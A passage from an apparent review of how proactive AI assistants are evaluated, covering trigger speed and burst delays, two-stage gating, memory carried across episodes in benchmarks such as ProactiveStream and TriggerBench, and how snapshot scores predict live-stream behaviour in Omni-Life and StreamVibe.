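Writing the task first was by far the slowest method, because the model generated an average of 139 tokens (short pieces of text) for each event. With a check every 15 seconds, this method would keep the laptop busy for 48 minutes of every hour. With a check every ten seconds, each one would take longer than the gap between them, and the backlog would keep growing. The graph model also needs less memory. Its weights take up about 220 megabytes, compared with 1.5 gigabytes for the smaller language model and 16 gigabytes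 for the larger.

The graph model still does some language processing, because it relies on a ready-made text encoder to turn each description into numbers. This step takes 7 or 8 of the 11 milliseconds on the server. The comparison includes only small language models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so it does not show that the graph model would outperform the best current ones. The trigger that writes first may have a low AUC partly because it outputs only a yes or no, which gives it little room to rank events.

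The result shows that a trigger can be both faster and more accurate than some widely used language models. But the 11 milliseconds cover only the trigger's decision. Once it fires, a language model still has to write the suggestion, which took 1.5 to 21.8 seconds, depending on the model and how its provider served it.

### Twenty events at once

Human activity comes in bursts, so an average time per event can hide long waits. Suppose a phone reconnects after a flight and 20 notifications arrive together. If the assistant processes them one at a time and each takes *s* seconds, the decision on the *n*th notification comes after *n* × *s* seconds. The last decision therefore comes after

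- 20 × 3.927 = 78.5 seconds, or about 79, if the trigger writes a task first;
- 20 × 0.01113 = 0.22 seconds with the graph model.

The average wait for a decision is 41 seconds in the first case and 0.12 seconds in the second. On the laptop, the trigger that writes first would take about four minutes to process the burst. An urgent voicemail at the end of the queue would wait the whole time, although it takes only 12 seconds to process.

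A server could shorten the queue by processing several events in parallel. The assistant could also read all 20 notifications together and make one decision. That would save time and might help it notice that several messages concern the same problem, but it would replace 20 decision points with one, so a tester has to report whether the scores are for separate decisions or a combined one.

Calls to the language model can queue up even when the trigger is fast. If the graph model fired as often as it did on ProactiveBench, about 16 of the 20 notifications would lead to a language model call. GPT-5.4 took 2.4 seconds per suggestion, so if it handled the calls one at a time, the last suggestion would be ready after about 39 seconds.

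The less often a trigger fires, the more model calls it avoids. Liu and colleagues also applied their trigger to two models that Lu and colleagues had trained earlier, removing the suggestions made when it would not have fired. This would have avoided 21% of the calls to one model and 25% to the other, and it raised F1 by 0.9 and 1.4 points. Far fewer events require help on a real phone, so a trigger there could avoid a much larger share of calls if it did not fire for most events.

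### What a fast gate can miss

In a two-stage design, a lightweight trigger decides which events reach a slower model. The slower model can reject events that the trigger passed by mistake, but it cannot recover events that the trigger blocked. If the trigger passes 90% of the moments that call for help and the slower model recognises 90% of those, the assistant catches only 81%. False alarm rates multiply in the same way. If the trigger passes half of the moments that call for silence and the slower model speaks at a fifth of those, the false positive rate is 10%. Developers therefore have reason to make the trigger lenient and let the slower model do most of the rejecting, although running the slower model more often takes more compute.

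Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, reserve the slower stage for doubtful cases. A fast pass estimates the probability that the user needs help, *p*<sub>need</sub>, and the probability that the user would accept an offer, *p*<sub>accept</sub>. The assistant intervenes if

*p*<sub>accept</sub> ≥ C<sub>FA</sub> / (C<sub>FA</sub> + *p*<sub>need</sub> × C<sub>FN</sub>)

C<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and C<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a missed need. When the need is certain, the threshold has the same form as the one derived from Horvitz's work, with the cost of a miss in place of the benefit of helping. The threshold rises as the need becomes less likely. If the fast estimate of *p*<sub>accept</sub> falls within a set margin of the threshold, the model makes a single slower pass with more reasoning before it decides.

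In the clinic example, again with invented numbers, suppose a missed need is four times as bad as a false alarm and the margin is 0.1.

| Moment | *p*<sub>need</sub> | Threshold | *p*<sub>accept</sub> | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed call, 14:12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Slower pass, because the estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold |
| Voicemail, 14:13 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Immediate alert |
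| Voicemail, misread as routine | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.10 | Immediate silence |

The last row shows the weakness of the design. The slower pass runs only when the fast model is near the threshold, so it never runs if the fast model confidently mistakes the voicemail for a routine school announcement. Widening the margin would send more of these cases to the slower pass, but would also require more computing and lengthen delays. A tester can look for such mistakes by running the slower pass on a random sample of the events where the assistant stayed silent.

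The rule also depends on accurate probabilities, and it can miss more needs than a fixed threshold if they are wrong. Fu and colleagues tested thresholds without the rest of their system. A fixed threshold of 0.5 had a recall of 92.4% and an F1 of 80.7%, while a threshold that changed with the estimated need had a recall of 72.4% and an F1 of 70.3%. The researchers attribute the difference to poorly calibrated estimates of need.

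The full system, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on examples from the larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 86.6% on ProactiveBench, compared with 83.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Human experts also preferred it, by 84.9% to 82.1%. The paper's headline gain of 20 points is over the best model from the original ProactiveBench study. That comparison is less reliable because the earlier score came from the benchmark's reward model, while *PRISM* used a panel of three language models as judges, one of them DeepSeek-R1. Without this training, Qwen3-8B scored 73.3% in *PRISM*'s setup and 26.1% when Liu and colleagues ran it with the original prompt and reward model, so much of the 20-point gain could come from the change in test conditions.

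Average delay can also understate how long a two-stage assistant takes on doubtful events. If the fast pass takes 0.1 seconds and one event in ten also needs a slower pass of five seconds, the average is 0.6 seconds. But each of those doubtful events takes 5.1 seconds, and they may include some of the most urgent.

### Accuracy, delay and cost in one result

Results for two models on Gaia2 show why testers need to report accuracy, cost and speed. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 34.8% of all scenarios and GPT-5 (low) 34.6%, which is effectively a tie. Claude cost about three times as much to run but worked much faster, and it completed 8.1% of the time-sensitive scenarios compared with 2.3% for GPT-5. A buyer most concerned with cost would therefore choose GPT-5, while one who needed punctual help would choose Claude. *SentinelBench* shows a similar trade-off within a single model, GPT-5.4, which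 reacted sooner with *sleep* but completed fewer tasks and cost far more.

Froger and colleagues combine two of the measures by plotting how many scenarios each model solves within a given budget. A tester of proactive assistants could add a deadline and count the needs an assistant meets before the actionable window closes, at a stated cost per day. False alarms would still need their own count. Testers should measure the delay from the event to the visible alert, on named hardware, and report both the median and the slowest 5% of responses, since a burst affects the slowest most. The daily cost has to include the quiet hours, when polling still costs money.

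## Memory carried from one episode to the next

An assistant that runs for weeks has to use what it learned in one episode to make decisions in later ones. It must store the right information, find it at the right moment and notice when it is out of date. Errors in these steps affect the score in an event-stream test, but not in a snapshot test that supplies a ready-made profile.

### Facts, habits, open needs and past interventions

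If the parent in the clinic example kept using the same assistant, the assistant would have to carry forward four kinds of memory. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of memory | Example | What can happen if it is lost or out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the user | The child's school closes at 15:30 | The assistant sends the parent there after closing time |
| Recurring habits | The partner collects the child on Thursdays | The partner changes jobs, and the assistant stays silent on a Thursday when nobody is coming |
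| Needs still open | The school wants a form back by Friday | The assistant forgets the form, or asks for it after the parent has returned it |
| Its own interventions and the user's response | The parent read the 14:13 alert and dismissed a parcel notice | The assistant repeats the alert and keeps sending parcel notices |

A fact holds until something changes it, while a habit is a pattern the assistant has to infer from many events. The assistant should drop an open need once someone has met it. Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for remembering to do something later, and *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to open needs. The assistant keeps a list of unfinished intentions and decides which, if any, calls for action now. Once the assistant has given one-off help, the intention behind it should not trigger the same help again.

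To avoid repeating interventions, an assistant needs up-to-date information about the situation as well as a record of what it has already done. Yang, Liang and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant that has reminded the user about a pot. Later, the pot may still need attention, or the user may have taken it off the stove, and the record of the reminder is the same in both cases.

Different memory errors can cause the same wrong alert. Suppose the assistant tells the parent to go to the school at 14:40, after the partner has collected the child. It may have failed to store the partner's text, stored the text but failed to find it, or relied on a note from 14:13 that the child was waiting. A tester who scores only the alert cannot tell which error occurred.

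### ProactiveStream: 17 streams and an empty memory

ProactiveStream, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, tests memory over days and weeks. Its 17 streams contain 4,539 events from three sources:

- *Physical activity:* 1,456 events from nine participants in the HeartSteps trial. Each event gives details such as recent steps, location type and weather.
- *Homes:* 1,624 events from motion and door sensors in four homes, taken from the CASAS smart-home recordings.
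- *Software projects:* 1,459 events from four public projects on GitHub, such as code changes and comments on bugs.

The assistant starts every stream with an empty memory, so it cannot carry information from one stream to another. Every event counts towards the score.

The reference label for an event is "intervene" if the event, alone or combined with earlier ones, reveals a new need and a practical, low-risk way to help. In one software project, a developer asked on 23 June 2025 for the steps to reproduce a crash, but the person who had reported it could not supply them. A comment on 30 June described the steps, and that comment is labeled "intervene" because someone could now test the crash. An assistant that remembered only the last three days would no longer have the developer's request.

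For each need, the "intervene" label normally goes only to the first event where help is possible, whatever the assistant did earlier. If an assistant misses that event and speaks at the next one, it usually gets both a miss and a false alarm, although a real user might have welcomed the late help. A later event can get a new "intervene" label if the evidence becomes stronger or the need changes.

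HeartSteps participants were receiving walking suggestions at random, but the benchmark leaves those suggestions out of the events, so some walks that look like habits may have been responses to the trial's app.

### Three layers of memory

The assistant that Li and colleagues built, called ProactMem, keeps three layers of memory.

1. *Recent events.* The first layer is the 72-hour record described earlier. At the usual rate, it holds about 12 events for a HeartSteps participant and 87 for a home.
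2. *Daily summaries.* At the end of each day, a language model summarises the user's activities and cites the events behind each one. A program then checks the facts in the summary against those events.
3. *Habits.* After every seven daily records, a language model proposes patterns, each with a trigger, an expected behaviour and a time window. A program replays the recorded days to test each pattern before the assistant can use it.

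For each new event, the language model receives the recent events, the current week's summaries and up to three matching habits. If the user has already done what a habit predicts, the program leaves that habit out. The model proposes either intervening or staying silent, and a separate program blocks proposals that repeat an earlier intervention.

### Testing one habit

The replay test counts the days on which the trigger occurred and the expected behaviour followed (*n<sub>f</sub>*), and the days on which the trigger occurred but the behaviour did not follow (*n<sub>v</sub>*). It ignores days with missing observations. It then calculates two values:

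confidence = n<sub>f</sub> / (n<sub>f</sub> + n<sub>v</sub>)

lift = confidence / base rate

The base rate is how often the behaviour occurs in the same time window on all observed days, with or without the trigger. A habit becomes active if it has at least three supporting days, a confidence of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 1.

Suppose the model proposes that when the user gets home by 18:00, they go for a walk before 20:00. In the invented week below, the user did not wear the step counter on Thursday.

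| Day | Home by 18:00? | Walk before 20:00? | How the test counts the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | Yes | Supports the habit |
| Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Supports the habit |
| Wednesday | Yes | No | Counts against it |
| Thursday | Yes | Unknown | Ignored |
| Friday | No | No | Base rate only |
| Saturday | Yes | Yes | Supports the habit |
| Sunday | No | Yes | Base rate only |

Three days support the habit and one counts against it, so the confidence is 3/4, or 0.75. The user walked on four of the six observed days, a base rate of about 0.67, so the lift is 1.125 and the habit passes. If the user had also walked on Friday, the base rate would have been 5/6 and the lift 0.9, so the habit would have failed. Walking would then have been less common on days with the trigger than on the others.

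These thresholds are low. If someone walks every evening, the confidence, base rate and lift are all 1, so the habit passes even though getting home early makes no difference. Chance can also produce a habit. If the user decides whether to walk by tossing a coin, there is a 31% chance that four observed days with the trigger will include at least three walks, which is enough to meet the first two conditions.

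ProactMem continues to check a habit after accepting it. Two failures in a row lower its priority, and four suspend it. If the user gives up walking, the assistant suspends the habit after four days on which the trigger occurs. The coin-toss habit would last an average of 30 such days before failing four times in a row.

### What each layer contributed

Li and colleagues compared ProactMem with five other systems, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Mem0, A-MEM and Graphiti are general memory systems, while ProactiveAgent and ContextAgent come from earlier work on proactive help. The table gives each system's F1, with its false positive rate in brackets.

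| System | Physical activity | Homes | Software projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProactMem | 48.8% (46.1%) | 58.6% (10.3%) | 55.4% (18.1%) |
| A-MEM | 43.3% (56.0%) | 42.9% (14.1%) | 43.7% (24.0%) |
| Mem0 | 44.5% (81.0%) | 20.1% (7.3%) | 31.4% (5.3%) |
| Graphiti | 40.3% (52.0%) | 40.4% (13.5%) | 37.7% (23.3%) |
| ContextAgent | 42.4% (50.0%) | 41.6% (11.7%) | 32.8% (28.2%) |
| ProactiveAgent | 43.9% (64.5%) | 30.1% (6.8%) | 28.7% (49.7%) |

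ProactMem's overall F1 was 52.6%, compared with about 43.3% for A-MEM, the next best. Mem0 varied most between types of stream, with a recall of 97.8% on physical activity and 17.4% in the homes.

The researchers also tested ProactMem with fewer layers. The next table shows how many needs it caught, calculated from the published recall and the number of needs each layer added.

| Memory available | Physical activity (365 needs) | Homes (190 needs) | Software projects (174 needs) |
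|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events | 219 (60%) | 92 (48%) | 70 (40%) |
| Recent events and daily summaries | 223 (61%) | 107 (56%) | 134 (77%) |
| All three layers | 280 (77%) | 140 (74%) | 156 (90%) |

Daily summaries made the biggest difference in the software projects, while habits mattered more for people's activity. This is probably because a bug can stay open for days without following a routine, while people often do the same thing at similar times. Adding habits also lowered the false positive rate on all three types of stream, even the homes, where each stream lasts only 14 days and ProactMem has no habits to use in the first week.

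Checking the memories helped too. Without the replay test for habits, F1 fell to 42.7% on physical activity, 54.4% in the homes and 48.1% in the software projects. On physical activity, that would put ProactMem behind three of the five other systems. Recall fell along with precision, possibly because false habits took some of the three places available for each decision. Removing the fact check on daily summaries lowered F1 less, by 1.3 to 3.9 points.

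Li and colleagues developed the benchmark and the winning system together, and they finalised the test protocol only afterwards. Their choices may therefore favour ProactMem even though they never trained it on the labels. They acknowledge that an independent test on new data is still needed. The comparisons between versions of ProactMem are more convincing than its nine-point lead, because every version had the same developers and most of the same settings.

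### Repeated alerts and the user's response

ProactMem's duplicate filter, which uses a record of past interventions, blocked 66 false alarms in the software projects but also 17 warranted interventions. Precision rose from 36.7% to 40.1%, while recall fell from 99.4% to 89.7%.

Many repeats still got through in the homes. In a separate analysis, the researchers used a model to help group needs into episodes, then compared each alert with ProactMem's earlier alerts. Of 39 alerts in one home, 10 were the first useful alert about a need, 6 were follow-ups that added something new, 17 were redundant, and 6 matched no need. The filter compares details such as the room and the resident's activity, so it may treat a repeated alert as new when the resident walks into the kitchen. On physical activity, only 1 of 86 alerts was redundant, but 60 matched no need, so a better record of past alerts would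 not have helped much.

ProactiveStream cannot test whether an assistant learns from the user's response, because the people in the recordings never received its alerts. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, a computer assistant that does learn this way. Coco treats a suggestion as right if the user engages with it and wrong if the user rejects it. Learning from these responses alone could make Coco speak less and less, leaving it with fewer responses to learn from. So Coco also looks at what the user does after it stays silent, and marks some silences as missed opportunities. A fixed replay can provide evidence of missed opportunities too, because it contains the user's later activity.

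### Longer history in ProAgentBench

Tang and colleagues tested two ways of giving a model more history. In the first, they gave it between 10 seconds and 10 minutes of recent computer activity. F1 for deciding when to help rose gradually with more history. Accuracy in predicting what kind of help the user wanted (*intention accuracy*) also rose, but improved little beyond five minutes. Even the longest window covered only ten minutes, so the experiment does not show whether information from earlier days helps.

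In the second, models had access to the user's long-term history in several forms. One was a *knowledge graph*, which stores the user's habits as a network of linked items. Another was *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which searches past records for passages similar to the current situation and adds them to the prompt.

| Memory | Accuracy on when to help | Intention accuracy | F1 on when to help |
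|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.537 | 0.312 | 0.675 |
| RAG | 0.550 | 0.332 | 0.681 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.601 | 0.396 | 0.716 |

The knowledge graph clearly improved the predictions, but the models still often offered help when none was needed. If half the test moments call for help, as the benchmark's other results imply, these scores correspond to a recall of nearly 100% and a false positive rate of about 80%, compared with about 89% without memory. The graph seems to have helped more with predicting what the user wanted than with recognizing when no help was needed.

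### Why answering questions is not enough

Many memory tests give a model a long conversation and then ask about it. If a parent has mentioned a school form, for example, the tester might ask, "When does the school want the form back?" From that question, the model can tell that it should remember something, which words to search for and when to respond. If the parent is instead leaving for the school on Friday morning and nobody asks about the form, the assistant has to connect the trip to the form on its own.

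*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by testing both abilities on the same conversations. In one example, the user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of the car, talks about other things and later says, "I've arrived." The model should then remind the user about the cello. A separate test asked the model directly where the cello was. The researchers checked that a strong model could solve each case when it saw only the two relevant statements, and that the later statement alone did not prompt the reminder.

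The strongest models answered about 98% of the direct questions correctly, even in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but their unprompted reminders became less reliable as conversations grew. When conversations were lengthened to 40,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate at giving needed reminders fell from 73.4% to 51.2%. The rate for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning fell only from 98.2% to 92.6%.

Question tests also miss unnecessary reminders, because every question calls for an answer. Zhang and colleagues included conversations in which the problem no longer applied or the user had already dealt with it. In the shorter versions, GPT-5.2 correctly stayed silent in only 43.9% of these cases. GPT-4o, an older model, stayed silent in 82.7% but gave only 62.9% of the needed reminders.

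Memory software did not reliably help. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy was 60.0% when it could read the whole conversation, 53.2% with Mem0, 51.6% with RAG and 41.4% with A-MEM. These three systems search for text that resembles the latest message, and a message like "I've arrived" does not resemble an earlier remark about a cello. In three of the benchmark's five categories, more than 94% of the paired statements had no content words in common. A simplified version of Letta, another memory system, scored 62.3%. It keeps important facts permanently in the prompt, so the model does not have to search for them.

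Searching also becomes riskier as the memory grows, because more entries can match by accident. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) tests this by varying the number of stored memories and counting a false alarm whenever the assistant speaks when no memory is relevant. Some of its methods use a threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate with eight memories. If each irrelevant memory had the same independent chance of a match, the rate would rise to 47% with 100 memories and nearly 100% with 1,000. Real memories are not independent, but the calculation illustrates why a threshold that works in a short test can fail after a year of use.

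*MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how well an assistant finds a memory and how well it chooses the moment to speak. The benchmark combines first-person video with a written history of about a year, and about 0.2% of the text is relevant. The assistant must speak exactly once, within the right window, and say something appropriate. GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded in 96% of cases when the researchers supplied both the memory and the moment, 38% when it had to choose the moment itself, and 15% when it was given the moment but had to retrieve the memory.

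This kind of experiment can identify the cause of the wrong 14:40 alert in the clinic example. The tester first checks whether the assistant stored the partner's text, then reruns the decision with the text supplied. If the text was in storage and supplying it fixes the mistake, the assistant failed to retrieve it. If the assistant still sends the parent to the school with the text supplied, it misjudged the evidence.

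Unprompted recall is also difficult when the needs come from a single week. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulates seven days in which an assistant continues with another activity while watching for the moment to carry out postponed tasks. The best combination tested, which used GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 65.1%.

### APM-Bench: remembering earlier video sessions

*Persistent Memory for Real-World Egocentric Streaming Video Assistants* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces APM-Bench, which tests assistants that watch first-person video with breaks between sessions. It contains 549 sessions grouped into 104 sequences of related activities, such as making desserts on different days. The average sequence has 69 minutes of video, but hours or days may pass between sessions.

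The table compares Gemini 3.6 Flash, tested with two forms of memory, to a smaller model that sees only the last four frames. The first row gives accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions. The other rows give scores out of 100 that combine the decision to speak with the quality of the response or explanation.

| Task | Gemini with stored video | Gemini with text summaries | Small model without memory |
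|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about earlier sessions | 69.4% | 47.5% | 27.2% |
| Giving a reminder the user requested in an earlier session | 61.8 | 51.0 | 32.1 |
| Offering unprompted help based on past experience | 26.5 | 28.8 | 26.5 |
| Guiding the user through a resumed task | 25.6 | 26.0 | 22.6 |

Stored video made a large difference on the questions but almost none on unprompted help, where Gemini did no better than a model without memory. Part of the reason is that the score also rewards correct silence, so the small model earned points at many moments by rarely speaking. On a measure of only the choice between speaking and staying silent, Gemini with stored video scored 51.6% for unprompted help, barely above the 50% expected from chance. It scored 77.6% for reminders that the user had requested, because the request specified what to watch for.

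Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues gave three systems only the necessary evidence from earlier sessions. Accuracy on the questions rose by 20 to 31 points, but scores for deciding when and how to respond remained between 29 and 52.

Grouping the video into related sessions makes recall easier than it would be in daily life. When the researchers restored the video recorded between the selected sessions, another model, Seed-2.0-Lite, dropped from 56.9% to 42.0% accuracy on questions about the past. Storing all the video also takes more space and slows responses. An hour of video took up about 3 gigabytes, while Gemini's text summary of an hour took up about 3 kilobytes. Gemini's average response time was 46 seconds with stored video and 15 seconds with summaries.

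An assistant with limited storage should also recognise when it no longer has the evidence. In another test, models could access only the two most recent completed sessions. Gemini answered 85.4% of the questions correctly when those sessions contained the evidence, but recognised only 59.2% of the cases where the evidence was missing. An assistant with this weakness might tell the parent that nobody has collected the child because it no longer has the partner's text.

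APM-Bench carries memory from one session to the next but tests each moment separately, so it is a prefix checkpoint test as defined earlier. It can show whether an assistant uses what it saw last week, but not whether the assistant remembers giving the same advice a minute ago.

### π-Bench: what earlier sessions save the user

Memory can also reduce how much a user has to explain. *π-BENCH* (2026) simulates five users, including a researcher and a pharmacist, each working with an assistant over 20 sessions. The sessions share a set of files, and some tasks depend on earlier ones. Each task starts with a request that leaves out some of the user's requirements, called *hidden intents*, such as a file-naming convention from a previous session.

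The benchmark produces two main scores. *Proactivity* is the share of hidden intents that the assistant fulfils without being told or uncovers by asking a relevant question. *Completeness* is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies. If the assistant misses a hidden intent, the simulated user eventually explains it, so an assistant that waits to be told can still complete the task.

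To measure the value of memory, the researchers removed the earlier sessions from groups of related tasks and tested three models on the last task in each group. Proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, but completeness fell by only 2.5. Measuring only the finished work would have made memory look almost unimportant, because that leaves out the extra explaining the user had to do.

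Even the proactivity score may understate the value of memory. An assistant that forgets the naming convention and asks for it again gets the same credit as one that remembers it, although the user has to answer twice. Unlike a phone stream, the benchmark usually starts each task with a request, so the assistant knows the user wants help and only has to work out what the user left unsaid.

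## How well snapshot scores predict behaviour on a live stream

A snapshot score could predict behaviour on a stream in three ways. It might be close to the stream score, so that an assistant that catches 80% of needs in snapshots also catches about 80% on a stream. A company deciding whether to release an assistant needs this kind of match. The scores might differ but put the assistants in the same order, which is enough for a buyer choosing between two of them. Or the snapshots might show what kind of mistake an assistant will make, such as speaking too often, which is most useful to a developer trying to fix it.

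Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

### Omni-Life: 78% on questions, 3% on the stream

Hong, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Life*, tested 12 real-time systems on 400 videos of everyday situations, such as a toddler at risk of falling. The assistant should help at least once in 290 of the videos, which contain 555 moments when help is due, and stay silent throughout the other 110. They gave every system two tests on the same videos.

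One test has two multiple-choice questions per video. The content question is about what the assistant should say, and the timing question is about when it should speak. In the other test, the system receives a written task, such as watching a baby and warning of danger, and then watches the video at normal speed. This is a fixed replay with a running clock. The benchmark reports four streaming measures:

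- *Intervention recall* is the share of the 555 moments at which the system gave a correct response within the annotated window.
- *Intervention F1* also counts every other response as a false alert.
- *Silence success* is the share of the 110 quiet videos in which the system produced no output.
- *Full correct* is the share of the other 290 videos in which the system met every need and produced no unwanted output. The best system scored 4.48%, and people averaged 53.10%.

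| System | Content questions | Timing questions | Intervention recall | Intervention F1 | Silence success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of four) | 82.13% | 66.13% | 62.34% | 64.49% | 91.82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 78.25% | 51.25% | 3.42% | 5.45% | 93.64% |
| AURA | 65.75% | 31.00% | 12.61% | 1.63% | 0.91% |
| JoyAI | 63.00% | 19.00% | 20.00% | 1.67% | 0.00% |
| Gander | 34.00% | 12.00% | 1.08% | 2.05% | 99.09% |
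| MOSS-VL | 18.50% | 35.00% | 5.77% | 7.06% | 82.73% |

Gemini came within four points of the human average on the content questions, but on the streaming task it gave correct and timely help at only 19 of the 555 moments (about 3%), while people managed about 62%. The streaming task is therefore difficult but possible, and Gemini's score on the content questions did not predict how far behind people it would be on it.

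The snapshot and streaming rankings did not match. Across all 12 systems, the rank correlation between content accuracy and intervention F1 is −0.17. Timing accuracy correlated more strongly with F1, at 0.53, but with only 12 systems this could be chance. The streaming ranking is also uncertain because it rests on so few successes; MOSS-VL came first on F1 with 32 successes.

JoyAI and Gander both did badly on the timing questions, but those scores did not show that JoyAI would speak constantly on the live stream and Gander hardly at all. JoyAI had the highest recall, but its F1 implies roughly 12,700 responses, of which fewer than one in 100 was correct and on time. It also spoke in every video that called for silence. Gander stayed silent in 109 of the 110 quiet videos, but a system that never spoke would have had a silence success of 100%, and Gander caught only six needs.

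### Why the two Omni-Life tests are not equivalent

The two tests differ in more than streaming, so Gemini's 75-point gap doesn't measure the effect of streaming alone. The snapshot questions prompt the model to respond and include the right answer among their options. For some questions, the model has the whole clip, including what happened after the moment help was due. The questions also cover the quiet videos, which recall leaves out. An answer in the wrong format scores zero, which may partly explain why MOSS-VL did so poorly on the content questions.

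The streaming results suggest that Gemini's main problem was failing to speak when help was due. For 84% of these moments, it gave no response at or after the start. When it did speak in time, its content was correct in about 46% of cases, so its content was also less reliable than its score on the questions suggests.

Late responses explain little of the gap, since no system's recall rose by more than six points when Hong and colleagues extended every window by ten seconds. Prompting explains more of it. Repeating the task to Gemini every five seconds raised its recall to 20.54%, but its unwanted responses rose from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute of expected silence. The reminders may have worked because they repeated the task or because each new message invited a reply, and the experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations.

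### StreamVibe: the same videos at chosen moments and in full

*StreamVibe* allows a closer comparison because its two evaluations use the same requests, kind of response and scoring. The pointwise evaluation is a prefix checkpoint test that supplies a correct history, and the trajectory evaluation is a fixed replay with one decision per second. Both accept responses up to two seconds early or late.

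The benchmark has three kinds of request. An explicit request names the event to watch for, such as water coming to the boil. An implicit request gives only a general goal, such as keeping an eye on a dish. In a dynamic request, the user changes or adds to the instructions as the video continues.

Seven models took both tests. Two are versions of StreamVibe-VL, the researchers' own model: one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one after further reinforcement learning (RL). The table shows their F1 scores.

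| Model | Explicit, checkpoints | Explicit, replay | Implicit, checkpoints | Implicit, replay | Dynamic, checkpoints | Dynamic, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.0% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 32.5% | 72.2% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.6% | 46.3% | 65.3% | 27.2% | 72.1% | 22.8% |
| StreamVibe-VL (RL) | 72.0% | 22.9% | 59.1% | 25.5% | 66.3% | 13.3% |
| StreamVibe-VL (SFT) | 71.9% | 18.0% | 62.0% | 20.6% | 66.8% | 9.8% |
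| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 70.3% | 16.5% | 70.4% | 23.6% | 72.2% | 16.4% |
| JoyAI | 67.2% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 8.9% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.3% | 13.8% | 67.0% | 15.7% | 69.9% | 8.9% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main table swaps the explicit and implicit labels, but the appendix labels match the paper's breakdown by type of request.

Checkpoint scores predicted replay scores poorly. Every score was lower in the replay, with average F1 falling from 71% to 26% on explicit requests, from 65% to 22% on implicit ones and from 69% to 15% on dynamic ones.

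The rank correlation between checkpoint and live-stream scores is 0.96 for explicit requests, where only the bottom two models changed places, and 0.75 for dynamic requests. For implicit requests it is 0.04, so the checkpoint ranking barely predicted the live-stream ranking.

### A better measure from the same checkpoints

The low correlation for implicit requests seems to come partly from the use of F1. The published precision, recall and false positive rates imply that half of the implicit-request checkpoints call for a response, so a model that always responded would have an F1 of 66.7%. All seven models scored between 59% and 70%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored highest by responding at 90% of the checkpoints that called for help and 65% of those that called for silence.

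*Youden's index*, which is recall minus the false positive rate, is 0 for a model that always speaks and for one that never does. The next table shows how closely the models' ranking on each checkpoint measure matches their ranking by F1 in the replay. Using the index instead of F1 at the checkpoints greatly improves the agreement for implicit requests, improves it slightly for dynamic ones and lowers it slightly for explicit ones.

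| Checkpoint measure | Explicit | Implicit | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Recall minus false positive rate | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

On this evidence, the checkpoints contained useful information about how the models would rank on a stream, but F1 did not show it for implicit requests. The result needs confirmation on other models because only seven were tested, two of them were versions of the same model, and the index was chosen after the results were known.

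### Where the StreamVibe scores fell

In a replay, unlike at checkpoints, the model has to rely on its own history and the tester scores the whole stream. *StreamVibe* includes a condition between the two, in which the model answers at checkpoints but with its own history. In that condition, average F1 was 68% on explicit requests, 74% on implicit ones and 74% on dynamic ones. Two of these averages are higher than those with the correct history, so the models' own history cannot explain most of the drop.

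Replacing the correct history with the model's own history lowered average F1 more when the timing had to be exact. Without the two-second tolerance, the drop was between 16 and 20 points.

Much of the remaining drop probably comes from the stretches of video where no help is needed. The benchmark has 20,546 help points in 183.4 hours, or one every 32 seconds on average, while in a replay the model makes a decision every second. When needs are rarer, precision falls even if a model recognises them equally well. On explicit requests, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a recall of 80% at the checkpoints and 79% in the replay, but its precision fell from 82% to 48%. Most of the other models also lost a lot of recall.

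The hardest type of request also differed between the two tests. At the checkpoints, models did best on requests to report a single event, with an average F1 of 75.6%. In the replay, these had the lowest average of the explicit requests, 14.5%, compared with 28.1% for requests to report recurring events. A single-event video has one help point in just over two minutes, so a few false alerts outnumber the only possible success. A video of recurring events has about four help points in slightly less time.

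Models with similar error rates at the checkpoints also behaved differently in the replay. On implicit requests, JoyAI and Qwen3.5-9B both responded at about 82% of the checkpoints where they should have stayed silent. In the replay, JoyAI responded at 91% of the nearby quiet moments and Qwen at only 19%. A developer who saw only the checkpoint results would have expected both to speak almost constantly.

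Some systems only work on continuous video, so they cannot take the checkpoint test. One of these, ViSpeak, had an F1 of 32.4% on implicit requests in the replay, almost the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Choosing a model by its checkpoint score would have ruled ViSpeak out.

### From one answer per second to one action per step

*Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) studied how the accuracy of single answers relates to what an assistant would do for a person. It used recordings of people doing physical tasks, such as making a notebook with a binding machine. A mixed-reality assistant gave them instructions and moved to the next step only when they told it to.

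They asked each model once a second whether the user had finished the current step. They then calculated what would have happened if the assistant had given the next instruction at the first "yes". The data contain 1,179 steps and 32,304 questions for each combination of model and prompt. The researchers compared the accuracy of the single answers with two outcomes:

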